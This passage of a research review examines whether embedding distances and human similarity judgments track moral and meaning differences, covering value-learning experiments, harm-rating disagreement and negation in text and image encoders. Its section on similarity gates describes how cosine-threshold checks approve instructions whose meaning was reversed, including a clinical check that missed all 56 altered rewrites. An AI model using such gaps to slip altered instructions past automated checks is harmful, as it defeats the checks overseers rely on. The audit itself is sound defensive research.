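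In the supervised version, matching tweets had the same moral labels. For half of the training data, the tweet to push away had the opposite label, such as care for a tweet about harm. For the other half, it came from a different moral foundation. The unsupervised version used no labels and instead matched each tweet with a slightly altered encoding of itself and pushed random tweets away.

The supervised version of the embedding model produced clear clusters of moral categories, including on tweets left out of training. The original model and the unsupervised version didn't give meaningful similarities between the categories. The supervised version also did best on an independent dictionary of moral words. When an algorithm sorted the words into ten clusters, 71% of them belonged to their cluster's most common category under the supervised version, compared with 56% under the original model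 and 45% under the unsupervised version. This suggests that the original model contained some moral information, and training without labels made the clusters worse.

Even with supervised training, some opposites stayed fairly close. Among the training tweets, those about fairness had an average cosine of 0.78 with one another, but they were closer to tweets about cheating (0.35) than to tweets about care (0.25). Tweets about cheating were also closer to fairness (0.35) than to harm (0.27). This may be reasonable, because a tweet labeled "cheating" may condemn cheating and so express the same value as one that calls for fairness. Virtues were generally closer to other virtues than to vices, but someone who used these distances to separate praise from condemnation would still get many comparisons wrong.

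The labels did not remove the influence of topic either. Betrayal and subversion had a cosine similarity of 0.51, although the training was not designed to bring them together. The researchers found "Obama" and "protest" in both categories of tweets. Care and purity tweets shared the word "god", often in messages about Hurricane Sandy. A larger and more varied collection might weaken these links. The annotators often disagreed, and training on the majority label leaves out minority views.

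### When people disagree about similarity

Training distances to follow human judgment requires judgments that people share. In *Aligned Machine*, Li, Groos and Bent (2026) built a benchmark by asking 115 people 25 questions each about which of two pairs contained the more similar items. The pairs consisted of words, photographs or one of each. They compared the answers with cosine similarities from 12 embedding models. Seven text models matched people's answers on 57–69% of the word comparisons, and five models that handle both text and images matched them on 52–57% of comparisons overall. Guessing would match 50%.

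These scores look poor, but people hardly agreed with one another on some of the questions. When exactly two people had answered the same question, they gave the same answer 53% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement was 0.056, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of these questions mixed words and photographs, because the other questions usually had many more answers. On mixed questions, the models agreed with people 52–56% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. People may not share an order of similarity for random pairs of words or pictures, in which case more training cannot help much. Researchers would need to establish how far people agree about moral distances before blaming a model for failing to match them.

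### Differences the judgments did not cover

Training on ordinary similarity judgments would be most useful if it also improved distances for differences that the judgments did not cover. The AligNet results show some improvement of this kind. The THINGS choices mostly concern broad categories, yet six of the seven students improved on fine trios, which surprised the researchers. But much of that improvement did not need human data. Students of the unmodified teacher scored 55.3–59.8% on fine trios, and using the human-trained teacher instead added 0.1 to 6.9 points, compared with 8 to 19 on coarse trios.

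Other tests fit this pattern. AligNet brought the student models closer to people's similarity ratings within the categories of animals and cars, but had no clear advantage for fruits, furniture or vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that this is because THINGS contains more animals and vehicles. On a test of how alike small, distorted image patches look to people, scores changed by less than two points, and one student model got significantly worse on one part of it.

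A network may do well on THINGS without training on human similarity judgments. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports that a network trained to sort images into just eight classes matched human similarity judgments better than every pretrained model in the comparison, including models trained on far more data. This suggests that a network can score well on THINGS by getting the broad categories right, so a high score is little evidence that it has learned the finer differences.

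Training on overall similarity has particular trouble with differences that rarely decide a judgment. Suppose honesty decides one odd-one-out choice in a hundred. A network that ignores honesty and guesses on those trios still gets a third of them right, so it loses less than one percentage point of accuracy. A loss that small does little to change the network during training and is hard to notice in the total score. Splitting a similarity table into separate dimensions can help testers find such differences. *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which this method detected properties that RSA often missed.

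One remedy is to ask people about the difference that matters. In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025), participants saw three short videos of social scenes and chose the odd one out based on what the people in them were doing. The researchers trained a video model on these choices and tested it on 50 clips not used in training. Like the moral dictionary, this tests whether the training carries over to new items, but not whether it carries over to a new kind of difference. To test that, they could train on judgments of what people are doing and then test on whether someone in the scene is being deceived.

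None of these studies included such a test for harm or honesty. Until someone runs one, a developer who wants distances to track honesty should collect judgments about honesty itself. This requires deciding in advance which difference matters, as does looking for a direction.

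## Do human similarity judgments capture what people care about?

Two of the four views depend on human similarity judgments. People who expect convergence count agreement with these judgments as progress, and people who retrain networks use them as the target. Both assume that the judgments capture the differences people care about. If that assumption is wrong, a network could match the judgments perfectly and still place honest and dishonest answers close together. The good matches for objects, colours and rocks can't show whether the assumption is right.

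### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman published the best-known attack on similarity in 1970, in the essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (translated into French in 2020 as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*). In one example, a bystander at an airport compares bags by shape and colour, the pilot cares about their weight, and the owners care about where they are going. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them. In another example, two glasses hold a colourless liquid and a third holds a bright red one. The colourless pair look most alike, but one is water and the other is hydrochloric acid. The red liquid is water with vegetable dye, so someone who wants a drink needs to group it with the plain water.

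Counting all the properties that two things share doesn't remove the need to choose a respect in which to compare them. Goodman shows that if any class of things counts as a property, every pair shares the same number of properties and so is equally similar. In a world of n things, any two belong together to 2ⁿ⁻² classes. Suppose the world contains only an apple, a pear and a hammer. The apple and the pear share two classes, the one with just those two and the one with all three. The apple and the hammer also share two. For some pairs to be more similar than others, someone has to say which properties matter. Once they have, "similar in weight" means only "about equally heavy", so the notion of similarity adds nothing.

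That conclusion is too strong as a description of what people do. When researchers ask which of three objects is the odd one out, without saying in what respect, people agree far more often than chance, so they must be supplying similar respects themselves. Laboratory comparisons of tones or colours also produce orderly maps, but Goodman argues, in partial reply, that these comparisons create a measure of resemblance more than they reflect one, because the experimental conditions help to fix the respect. On this argument, a network that matches people's odd-one-out choices has learned what people attend to when comparing three photographs in an experiment, which may differ from what they attend to when deciding whom to trust.

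Two people can group the same acts differently without either being mistaken, because they are comparing them for different purposes, and a single distance can't match both groupings. Suppose a nurse gives a dying patient the prescribed dose of morphine, another nurse gives a patient a fatal dose to inherit the patient's house, and a landlord sabotages a heater, hoping to kill the tenant and sell the flat. Someone sorting news stories by subject would put the two nurses together, while someone judging how wrong the acts are would put the second nurse with the landlord.

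### Tversky's case against distance

*Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) argues that human similarity judgments do not reliably behave like distances. A distance must be the same in both directions and obey the triangle inequality, which means that going directly from a to c is never longer than going through b.

Tversky tested whether similarity judgments are symmetric by asking two groups of 77 Israeli students to rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries. For example, one group rated how similar Poland was to the USSR, and the other rated how similar the USSR was to Poland. On average, ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first. People also preferred to phrase comparisons in that order. Of 69 students, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" over the reverse.

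Tversky challenged the triangle inequality with an example rather than an experiment. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Cosine similarity imposes a similar constraint. If Jamaica and Cuba had a cosine of 0.9, and so did Cuba and Russia, each pair would be about 26° apart. Jamaica and Russia could then be at most about 52° apart, so their cosine would be at least 0.62.

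Context matters as well. Tversky asked which of three countries was most similar to Austria, and changed only one of the options:

| Options | Sweden | Hungary | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Poland as the third | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| With Norway as the third | 14% | 60% | 26% |

When the list included Poland, people tended to pair Poland with Hungary and match Austria with Sweden. When it included Norway instead, they tended to pair Norway with Sweden and match Austria with Hungary. Fixed distances can't account for both results, because Austria would have to be closer to Sweden than to Hungary in the first case and farther from it in the second.

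Tversky's alternative, the contrast model, describes each item as a set of features. If A and B are the features of a and b, then

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

The function f measures how prominent a set of features is. The first term adds to the similarity for features that a and b share, and the other two subtract from it for features that only a has and features that only b has. Suppose that a small country and a large one share features worth 5, and that the small one's distinctive features are worth 3 and the large one's are worth 10. Tversky assumed that people give more weight to the distinctive features of the first item in a comparison, so let θ be 1, α be 0.5 and β be 0.2. The similarity of the small country to the large one is then 5 − 1.5 − 2 = 1.5, and the similarity of the large country to the small one is 5 − 5 − 0.6 = −0.6.

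The weights people give to shared and distinguishing features also depend on the question. In one experiment, 67% of people said that West and East Germany were more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal were. In a separate group, 70% said that the two Germanies were more *different* from each other than Ceylon and Nepal were. People knew more about the Germanies, so they could think of more shared features and more distinguishing ones. People may also weight these features differently when they rate how alike two items are than when they pick the odd one out, so human similarity data from different tasks shouldn't be treated as interchangeable.

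Distance can still be useful. Tversky called symmetry a useful approximation in many settings and did not think the Jamaica example refuted the triangle inequality. The effect in the Austrian case was also unusually large. Across all 20 pairs of lists, changing an option shifted choices by an average of 9 percentage points.

### Distance with adjustable weights

The psychologist Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distance can predict human judgments well if its dimensions are allowed to count for more or less depending on the task. A simple version of the idea is

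d(i, j) = √( Σ wₖ (xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)² )

where xᵢₖ is the position of item i on dimension k and wₖ is the attention that the task gives to that dimension. A follow-up by Nosofsky, *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, used 16 items that varied on dimensions people can easily attend to separately, as they can with the length and the tilt of a line. Nosofsky built one map of the items from the errors people made when identifying them. With the attention weights free to change, the same map accurately predicted how people would sort the items in four different tasks.

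The three acts can each be scored on topic, with 0 for medicine and 1 for housing, and on wrongness, from 0 to 1. The prescribed dose is at (0,0), the fatal dose at (0,1) and the sabotaged heater at (1,1). With weights of 0.8 for topic and 0.2 for wrongness, the fatal dose is 0.45 from the prescribed dose and 0.89 from the heater. With the weights swapped, it is 0.89 from the prescribed dose and 0.45 from the heater. Born and colleagues applied a similar idea to networks by letting a context image set the weights.

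So Goodman and Tversky's objections are strong against a single fixed distance and much weaker against a map whose dimensions people can reweight. But reweighting helps only if the map includes the right dimension, and a map built from people's comparisons will barely represent a difference that rarely determines how they compare things. Honesty may be such a difference. Researchers can measure whether ordinary similarity judgments reflect moral differences.

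### An experiment on learning values

The most direct test so far is in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* by Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024). They took 50 situations from the "Justice" part of ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios for testing language models, and rewrote them as short actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper", "Pay for a nice cup of coffee at the local cafe" and "Demand an Oscar from the academy because you already won the Golden Globe".

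They asked 200 people to rate how similar pairs of actions were, from 0 to 100, without telling them in what respect to compare them. Each of the 1,225 pairs received more than 20 ratings. Another 200 people rated the actions individually on ten scales, with 20 people for each scale. The scales included morality, honesty, fairness, compassion, loyalty and integrity, as well as some that have less to do with ethics, such as how difficult or enjoyable an action is.

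The researchers then built a similarity table for each of 20 language models. For 16 embedding models, they calculated distances between the embeddings. For four GPT models, they asked for a rating of how related the two actions were. A model's alignment was the rank correlation between its table and the human one. It ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, which is low. Tacheny found correlations above 0.8 between embedders and people on an ordinary sentence-similarity benchmark, so either these actions are much harder to compare, or people compare them by something the embedders mostly miss. (Most pairs on the list have little to do with each other, which would also lower the correlation.)

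The researchers then used each table as the kernel of a simple learning program. The similarities in a kernel determine how strongly what the program learns about one action affects its predictions for another. In the learning phase, the program could use 25 of the 50 actions. At each of 1,000 steps, it saw ten of them, chose one, and received a reward close to the average human rating of that action. It chose by Thompson sampling, which mostly picks the options with the highest predicted reward but sometimes tries ones whose rewards are uncertain. In the test phase, it chose among the other 25 actions without learning further. The researchers repeated this 100 times for each model.

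### Why similarity should help

The theoretical argument starts from the formula that a Gaussian process, one such learning program, uses to predict the scores of new actions:

ŷ = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

Here y lists the scores of the practised actions, K* holds the similarities between new and practised actions, and K holds the similarities among the practised ones. The prediction for a new action combines the known scores, with more weight on those of similar actions. Multiplying by K⁻¹ stops the program from counting nearly identical actions as separate evidence.

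Suppose the program was trained on two actions with invented scores: stealing a quarter, which people score at 10, and paying for a coffee, which they score at 80. Measured from the midpoint of 50, these scores are −40 and +30. Suppose also that the two actions are unrelated, so K⁻¹ changes nothing. The new action is refusing to pay a taxi driver after the ride. If its similarity is 0.8 to the theft and 0.2 to the coffee, the prediction is 0.8 × (−40) + 0.2 × 30 = −26, or 24 on the original scale, and the program will avoid it. A table that groups actions by whether they mention paying might reverse the similarities. The prediction is then +16, or 66, and the program will rate cheating the driver as acceptable.

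Wynn and colleagues work out how much the predictions change when the program's table differs from the human one. In the simplified cases they analyse, the prediction error grows as alignment falls, and errors in K* increase it more than errors of the same size in K. This makes sense, since K* determines which past lessons apply to a new case.

The argument leaves out the disputed step, however, because it measures a program's error against the predictions that the human table would give, not against what people actually value. If people ignored honesty when comparing actions, the human table would predict honesty badly, and a program that copied it would still have no error by this definition. The simplification is also severe, because it makes each new action equally similar to all the practised ones, whereas the taxi example depends entirely on differences in similarity. The mathematics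 shows that a different table gives different predictions, but only the experiment can show whether the human table is a good one.

### What the experiment found

Models with more human-like tables generally earned more reward on the 25 new actions, but the size of the effect varied a good deal between values. The table gives the rank correlation between alignment and average reward. The last column measures alignment only on the pairs in K*, which join a practised action to a new one.

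| What the program had to learn | While learning | On new actions | On new actions, alignment on K* only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Social status | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
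| Enjoyability | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 | −0.06 |

These effects are real and of respectable size, and the last column fits the prediction about K*. People weren't told to think about ethics when they rated similarity, but the table they produced still helps a program learn ethics. This result is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Goodman.

The significance levels are weaker evidence than they appear. Correlations this small could not reach the reported levels with only 20 models, so they must have been calculated across individual repetitions of the experiment. There may be 2,000 repetitions, but they draw on only 20 similarity tables, several of them from closely related models.

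The ten values are probably not ten independent tests, since an action like stealing from a shopkeeper is immoral, dishonest, unfair and unpopular. If people's similarity ratings reflected only whether an action is generally good or bad, that alone could produce most of the positive correlations. The results are weakest for enjoyability and difficulty, the two scales that seem least tied to being good or bad. Wynn and colleagues suggest instead that the result for difficulty was weak because difficulty varies so much from person to person, though both explanations could be right.

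The researchers also counted bad actions, those with a human score below 50. On new actions, better-aligned programs tended to take fewer bad ones for every value except difficulty. While learning morality, they tended to take slightly more (a correlation of 0.14). However, they took more actions scored just under 50 and far fewer scored near 0, which is arguably a safer way to make mistakes.

### Was it similarity, or something simpler?

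As a control, Wynn and colleagues compared the human table with one in which two actions are similar if their descriptions have similar lengths. On new actions, the program averaged 71 for morality with the human table and 52 with the length table. It chose immoral actions about 18 times in 1,000 steps with the human table and 438 times with the length table. For honesty the averages were 72 and 48, and for fairness 85 and 51.

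The researchers also tried rewarding the program for choosing long descriptions. During learning, the length table scored 80 and the human table 70, which shows that human-like similarity isn't the best choice for every task. On new actions, the length table scored 44 and the human table 48, although the length table should have done better. The researchers traced this to a few unlucky divisions of the 50 actions.

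In a further test, they gradually mixed more of the human table into each language model's table, and performance improved for every model. This is better evidence than the correlations because it changes only the similarities.

But length is a weak baseline, because we would expect human similarity judgments to contain more about morality than a character count does. A table based on topic or wording alone would be a harder comparison. Wording is a concern here because 23 of the 50 actions begin with "Demand" or "Refuse", and most of those describe someone being unreasonable, such as demanding a private jet from the neighbours. A table that grouped actions only by their first word would therefore carry some information about morality, and would probably agree with the human table to some extent.

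The list also has few pairs of actions that share a topic but differ in how wrong they are. One such pair consists of wearing a scary costume to a costume party and giving first prize to a girl who stole her costume design. The experiment therefore barely tests whether a table can distinguish such actions.

### From a necessary condition to a helpful one

In a 2023 preprint under the same title, Wynn and colleagues called representational alignment "a necessary (although not sufficient) condition for value alignment". The published paper correctly makes the weaker claim that it is a helpful factor.

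The preprint used no human data. The researchers gave 100 imaginary actions random morality scores m between −3 and 3, and defined the similarity of two actions as 6 − |mᵢ − mⱼ|. They then replaced some of the scores with new random ones before calculating the similarity table, and the more they replaced, the worse the program learned. Because similarity in this simulation is defined as closeness in morality, damaging the table was bound to make learning worse. The simulation doesn't test whether ordinary similarity, which also reflects topic and much else, is needed. A program would probably learn morality better from a table built this way from real moral ratings than from the human similarity table, though the two tables would look very different.

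The weakest result in the published paper also counts against necessity. The researchers let nine language models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, play the same game directly. Each model read a list of past actions and their rewards and then picked one of ten new options. The correlation between alignment and reward was only 0.1, and between alignment and immoral choices it was −0.16. Part of the reason is a ceiling. Most of the models averaged less than one immoral action in a whole run, and the worst averaged 2.9, which leaves little for alignment to improve. (They are also all from 2023 and 2024, and current models are far more capable.)

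A deeper reason is probably that the simple program had only a fixed table and 25 scored actions, while a language model can use everything it has learned about theft and taxis, whatever similarity rating it would give the two. In Nosofsky's terms, it can change the weights. If so, human-like similarity would matter most for systems that rely on a fixed distance, such as a filter that compares new requests with known harmful ones, or a program that has to learn someone's values from very few examples.

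### Whose judgments?

All the targets in the experiment were averages over English-speaking internet users in the United States. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using their data as a benchmark for whether a model is moral. They also assumed that similarity is symmetric, so their analysis could not have detected any asymmetry of the kind Tversky found.

Averaging ratings is misleading only when people disagree substantially. If half of the raters give a request 20 for harmfulness and the other half give it 80, the average is 50, a score nobody gave. To study how often harm judgments diverge, *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 chatbot prompts from 0 (a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (a request for help with child trafficking). A language model had written versions of each prompt at 11 intended levels of harm, and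 the researchers chose mostly borderline ones.

The intended levels had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the average human ratings, so people roughly agree on the order. But individual ratings varied widely, especially for prompts with intended levels between 0.4 and 0.8. Features of the prompt, such as whether it involved children or crime, explained 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' backgrounds and psychological traits explained only 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. People who had encountered more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower ones.

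The prompts' measured features and the raters' traits still leave a lot of variation unexplained. Some of it must be noise, since the same person might well rate a prompt 55 one time and 70 the next. Some of it is stable disagreement, because the safety models that Li and colleagues tested predicted ratings better when they adapted to each person. The benchmark overstates how much people disagree about ordinary requests, because it leaves out most of the clear cases. But a developer would most want distances to be right for borderline requests, and for those a single set of human-like distances would have to match some people's judgments and not others'.

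PluriHarms also found that people gave higher harm ratings to prompts about direct physical danger than to prompts about psychological or social harm. A distance trained on these ratings would learn that ranking, whether or not the developer agrees with it.

### An experiment that would settle more of it

The missing test would separate wrongness from topic and wording. Researchers could choose eight topics, such as medicine, housing and exams, and write two acceptable and two wrong actions for each, matching the wording of the acceptable and wrong actions as closely as possible. For example, "The nurse gives the prescribed dose" could be matched with "The nurse gives the fatal dose." The resulting 32 actions would form 496 possible pairs.

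People would rate how similar every pair of actions is, without being told what kind of similarity to judge, and later rate how wrong and how dishonest each action is. A learning program like Wynn and colleagues' would then practise on four of the topics and choose between acceptable and wrong actions within each of the other four. If its similarity table reflected only topic, both actions in a new topic would be equally similar to everything the program had practised on, so it would predict the same score for both and choose correctly half the time. Accuracy reliably above half would mean that people's ordinary similarity judgments reflect wrongness itself. A control table built only from word overlap would show whether cues in the wording were responsible.

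Only 32 of the 496 pairs share a topic and differ in wrongness, so the researchers would have to score those pairs separately. They should also repeat the test for honesty, including both dishonest but kind actions and honest but cruel ones, to separate honesty from general goodness.

If the human table passed, the researchers could train one network on overall similarity and an identical one on judgments of wrongness, then measure how much worse the first performs. If it failed, training a network to match it more closely would not help with these distinctions. To deal with disagreement, they could check whether a person's own similarity ratings predict that person's moral ratings better than the group average does. Wynn and colleagues' participants rated 140 pairs each, so one person would need three or four sessions of that length to complete the table.

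## Does distance follow meaning or wording when the two conflict?

In ordinary writing, reversing an instruction usually changes a word or two, while paraphrasing it changes nearly every word. A distance that responds mainly to wording will therefore put an instruction closer to its reversal than to a paraphrase. Some of the measures did this with the invented instructions about backups.

A common measure of word overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number that appear in either:

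J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

"Give the drug now" and "withhold the drug now" share three of their five distinct words, so their word overlap is 0.6. "Give the drug now" and "administer this medication immediately" mean the same thing but share none of their eight words, so their overlap is 0.

### An audit of similarity thresholds

Developers often compare two texts by the cosine similarity of their embeddings and act on whether the score passes a fixed threshold. One widely used tool drops a document as redundant at a threshold of 0.95, and another accepts an answer as correct if its cosine with a reference answer reaches 0.8. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested whether such scores can detect a change in what a text tells someone to do.

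The test set started from 20 short texts, ten for each of two tasks: telling whether two hypotheses are the same, and telling whether a rewritten instruction keeps its constraint. Each text had four variants, which combined the same or the opposite decision with high or low word overlap. These invented variants of "Give the drug now" show the design:

| | Word overlap of 0.6 | Word overlap of 0 |
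|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Give the medicine now | Administer this medication immediately |
| Opposite decision | Withhold the drug now | Hold off on any medication |

Frias ran nine configurations of seven embedding models on both tasks, which gave 18 results. AUROC here is the chance that a pair with the same decision has a higher cosine similarity than a pair with opposite decisions. To imitate the test sets that people naturally write, Frias first used only the high-overlap reversals and the low-overlap restatements. In 13 of the 18 cases, every reversal had a higher cosine similarity than every faithful restatement, so the AUROC was 0.000. It was at most 0.040 in the other five.

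Frias then used all four variants and compared decisions only between pairs with the same level of overlap. The AUROC now ranged from 0.440 to 0.815, with a median of about 0.73 or 0.74 on each task, so distance in most of the models tracked the decision to some extent. The most direct comparison was between reversals and paraphrases that each had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original. The two best encoders, bge and mxbai, scored about 0.90 on the hypotheses, and 0.79 and 0.82 on the constraints.

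Cosine separated high overlap from low overlap almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.975 in every case. When Frias compared pairs that differed much less in overlap, the AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.93. Changes of wording and changes of decision have no common unit, so these results can't show that embeddings are more sensitive to wording in general. They do show that embeddings are more sensitive to wording than to decisions when each changes by an amount typical of people's edits.

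A fixed threshold worked poorly even for the better encoders, because the best threshold typically differed by about 0.26 between high-overlap and low-overlap pairs. Frias tried five thresholds from published tools and advice. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of pair, never exceeded 0.70, and its median was 0.525, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

### A check that never raised an alarm

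Frias also audited a check in a working system. The check compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity is below 0.60. It missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. In one of them, an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness became an instruction to administer it, and the cosine similarity was still 0.96.

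A badly chosen threshold caused part of this failure. All 56 altered instructions and all 15 faithful rewrites had cosines above 0.83, so the check flagged none of them. But a better threshold would hardly have helped. Even when Frias chose the threshold using the test data, balanced accuracy stayed below 0.58. In the larger of the two sets of rewrites, the AUROC was 0.267, so faithful rewrites tended to score lower than altered ones.

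Weakened obligations, such as "must" changed to "should", and changed quantities both scored worse than negation. AUROC in the two sets was 0.000 and 0.125 for weakened obligations and 0.160 and 0.067 for changed quantities, compared with about 0.44 in both sets for negation. A high cosine between "must" and "should" is defensible as a measure of general similarity. The difference matters because of what the instruction is for, so a general-purpose embedding need not place the two words far apart.

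The obvious repairs did not work either. Switching to mxbai gave scores of 0.485 and 0.433 on the two sets, no better than chance. A classifier that used both word overlap and cosine reached 0.750 on the first set but only 0.533 on the second, which came from a separate writing session. In the first set, faithful rewrites had overlaps between 0.11 and 0.50, well below the average for altered ones, so high overlap suggested that a rewrite had been altered. In the second set, overlaps for faithful rewrites ranged from 0.06 to 0.79, so high overlap was no longer a useful sign of alteration.

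Frias also reports results for a natural language inference model, which takes both texts together and judges whether one follows from the other. Its AUROC fell from 0.83 on the first set to 0.53 on the second. The second set had only ten faithful rewrites, and the 95% interval ran from 0.36 to 0.71, so this is weak evidence against judging the two texts together.

Frias withdrew two claims during the study. The main one was that a reversal moves an embedding between 2.6 and 10.3 times less than a restatement does, which had held in all 180 comparisons. But the reversals had an average overlap of about 0.72 with the originals, and the restatements only about 0.06, a mismatch that the balanced test set was meant to remove. With overlap held constant, the reversal moved the embedding further than the restatement did in 29 of 36 comparisons. The other claim, about the relative size of the movements,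 depended on the same mismatch. The original ratios still describe the texts that a deployed check is likely to process, but they are not evidence that embeddings are insensitive to reversals.

The audit is small, with ten pairs per cell for each task and one annotator. The texts are all in the style of a single project, and most are short software and clinical instructions. Most results within one level of overlap are compatible with chance, and even the 0.90 for bge has a 95% interval from 0.73 to 1.00. Language-model agents, rather than independent people, carried out the review that led to the withdrawals. The reversed results on the unbalanced sets are too extreme for sample size to explain, but the ranking of the encoders could easily change with more data.

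### Changing one word

A larger set of sentences supports both parts of Frias's result. Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, had a language model write sentences around 1,200 different words and edit them in various ways. They then measured the average angle between the sentence vectors before and after each edit. A larger angle means a lower cosine. The table gives four of their seven models:

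| Edit | SBERT | SimCSE | Llama 3 | OpenELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym for one word | 18.1° | 9.4° | 12.4° | 8.6° |
| Antonym for one word | 27.2° | 21.0° | 17.0° | 9.9° |
| Added negation | 38.5° | 26.8° | 21.8° | 13.0° |
| Paraphrase | 42.6° | 26.2° | 27.2° | 20.1° |

A sentence tends to be closer to its opposite than to its paraphrase. In all seven models, a paraphrase turned the sentence's vector further than an antonym did. In six, a paraphrase also turned it further than a negation did, and in SimCSE the two were about equal.

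But swapping in an antonym changes as many words as swapping in a synonym, and the antonym turned the vector further in every model. So distance does respond to meaning when the amount of changed wording is roughly constant. The extra turn ranged from 1.3 degrees in OpenELM to 11.6 degrees in SimCSE.

### Absent or outweighed?

A distance may fail to separate an instruction from its reversal either because the representations don't encode the difference in meaning or because differences in wording outweigh it. Reweighting the space or using a particular direction can recover the distinction only in the second case.

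*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) found evidence that text embeddings capture at least some information about negation, but that other differences between sentences can outweigh it. Cao took sentences with close paraphrases, added a simple negation to each original, and checked whether the original was closer to the paraphrase or to its own negation. Across eight embedding models, the paraphrase was closer 77% of the time. When Cao used looser paraphrases, which people had rated between 0.6 and 0.8 for similarity, the negation was closer 52% of the time. The models treated a negated sentence as about as similar to the original as a loose paraphrase. This may be partly because researchers judge embeddings against human similarity ratings, and Cao points out that the usual rating scale is mainly about shared topic and detail.

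Cao's repair leaves the model unchanged and gives each coordinate a weight. For each coordinate, Cao subtracts its contribution to the cosine with the negation from its contribution to the cosine with the paraphrase. Averaging over the training examples and dividing by the largest value gives v_k. The weight is then

w_k ∝ exp(a v_k)

where a controls how strongly the weights differ. The backups show how this works. After the shared offset of (0,10,0), the instruction had a cosine of 0.98 with its reversal and 0.96 with its paraphrase. Using those three points as the only training example, with a = 1, multiplies the first coordinate by 1, the second by 0.12 and the third by 2.72. The cosine with the reversal falls to −0.65, and the cosine with the paraphrase is 0.61.

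In the real models, the weights raised accuracy from 77% to 82% and lowered the correlation with human similarity ratings only from 0.866 to 0.857. A harder test combined negations with antonyms and offered three options. Weights learned from 1,000 such examples raised accuracy from 59% to 75%, but weights learned from simple negation added only about two points. So the models must already have contained some information about negation that ordinary cosine similarity underused. The remaining errors could occur because the information is missing, or because it is spread over combinations of coordinates that separate weights can't isolate. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) also found individual coordinates in BERT, an older text encoder, that responded strongly to negation and to antonyms.

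The distinction between meaning and wording is clearest in models that match images with text. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, studied CLIP, which scores an image against a caption by the cosine of their vectors. When the caption named an object, an image containing the object outranked one without it 88% of the time. Adding "no" before the object should have reversed the ranking. Instead, the rankings with and without "no" had a correlation of 0.94, and when the caption included "no", an image without the object ranked higher only 11% of the time.

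The caption vectors did encode the negation, however. The change from "X" to "not X" pointed in a similar direction for different objects, with an average cosine of 0.62, and this direction alone favoured images without the object 70% of the time. To see why it had so little effect, Alshehri and colleagues split the vector t of a negated caption into the part that lies along the plain caption and the remainder. An image with vector v then has the score

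v · t = v · t_plain + v · t_remainder

Suppose that for "no dog", a photograph of a dog scores 0.30 from the plain part and −0.02 from the remainder, while a photograph of an empty street scores 0.15 and +0.02. The street scores higher on the remainder, but the dog has the higher total, 0.28 to 0.17. If we multiply the remainder by five, the street has the higher total, 0.25 to 0.20. In CLIP, amplifying the remainder this way raised the share of correct rankings from 12% to about 66%.

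Amplification did not help with "neither A nor B" captions, for which the remainder ranked images correctly only 17% of the time. Reversing the remainder's sign would give 83%, so the remainder contains information, but a system would have to identify which captions need the reversal.

*The Sound of Absence* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in models that match text with sound. In one model, negating a sound changed the text's vector only 12% as much as naming a different sound did.

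Alshehri and colleagues' fix handles negation outside the similarity score. Their method splits a caption into its objects, has CLIP score each one separately, and converts each score to a value p between 0 and 1. It replaces p with 1 − p for excluded objects, then combines the values according to whether the caption says "and" or "or". Accuracy at choosing which of two captions fitted an image rose from 58.3% to 85.5%, compared with 73.2% for the best fine-tuned version of CLIP. Performance on ordinary image search hardly changed. But the method relies on the caption naming the excluded object and marking it with a word like "no", so it would be harder to apply to "withhold", which has no separate negation to remove.

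### Training on reversals

Training can also make the distances themselves follow meaning, but it seems to need examples of texts that should be far apart. Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, trained versions of the MPNet encoder to match terms with their definitions. Before this training, its AUROC for telling correct definitions from negated ones was 0.470, slightly worse than chance. Training on 3.3 million matching pairs alone raised it only to 0.528. Adding hard negatives, which are near-copies of a definition with a different meaning, raised it to 0.984.

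The 0.984 probably overstates how well the encoder would handle reversals that people write, because the same kinds of rule produced the negated definitions for both training and testing. Training also made the encoder worse at matching paraphrases to phrases like "electric car", in which the first word implies an unstated relation. The original encoder ranked the correct paraphrase first 36% of the time, compared with 27% for a version trained without hard negatives and 19% for one trained with them.

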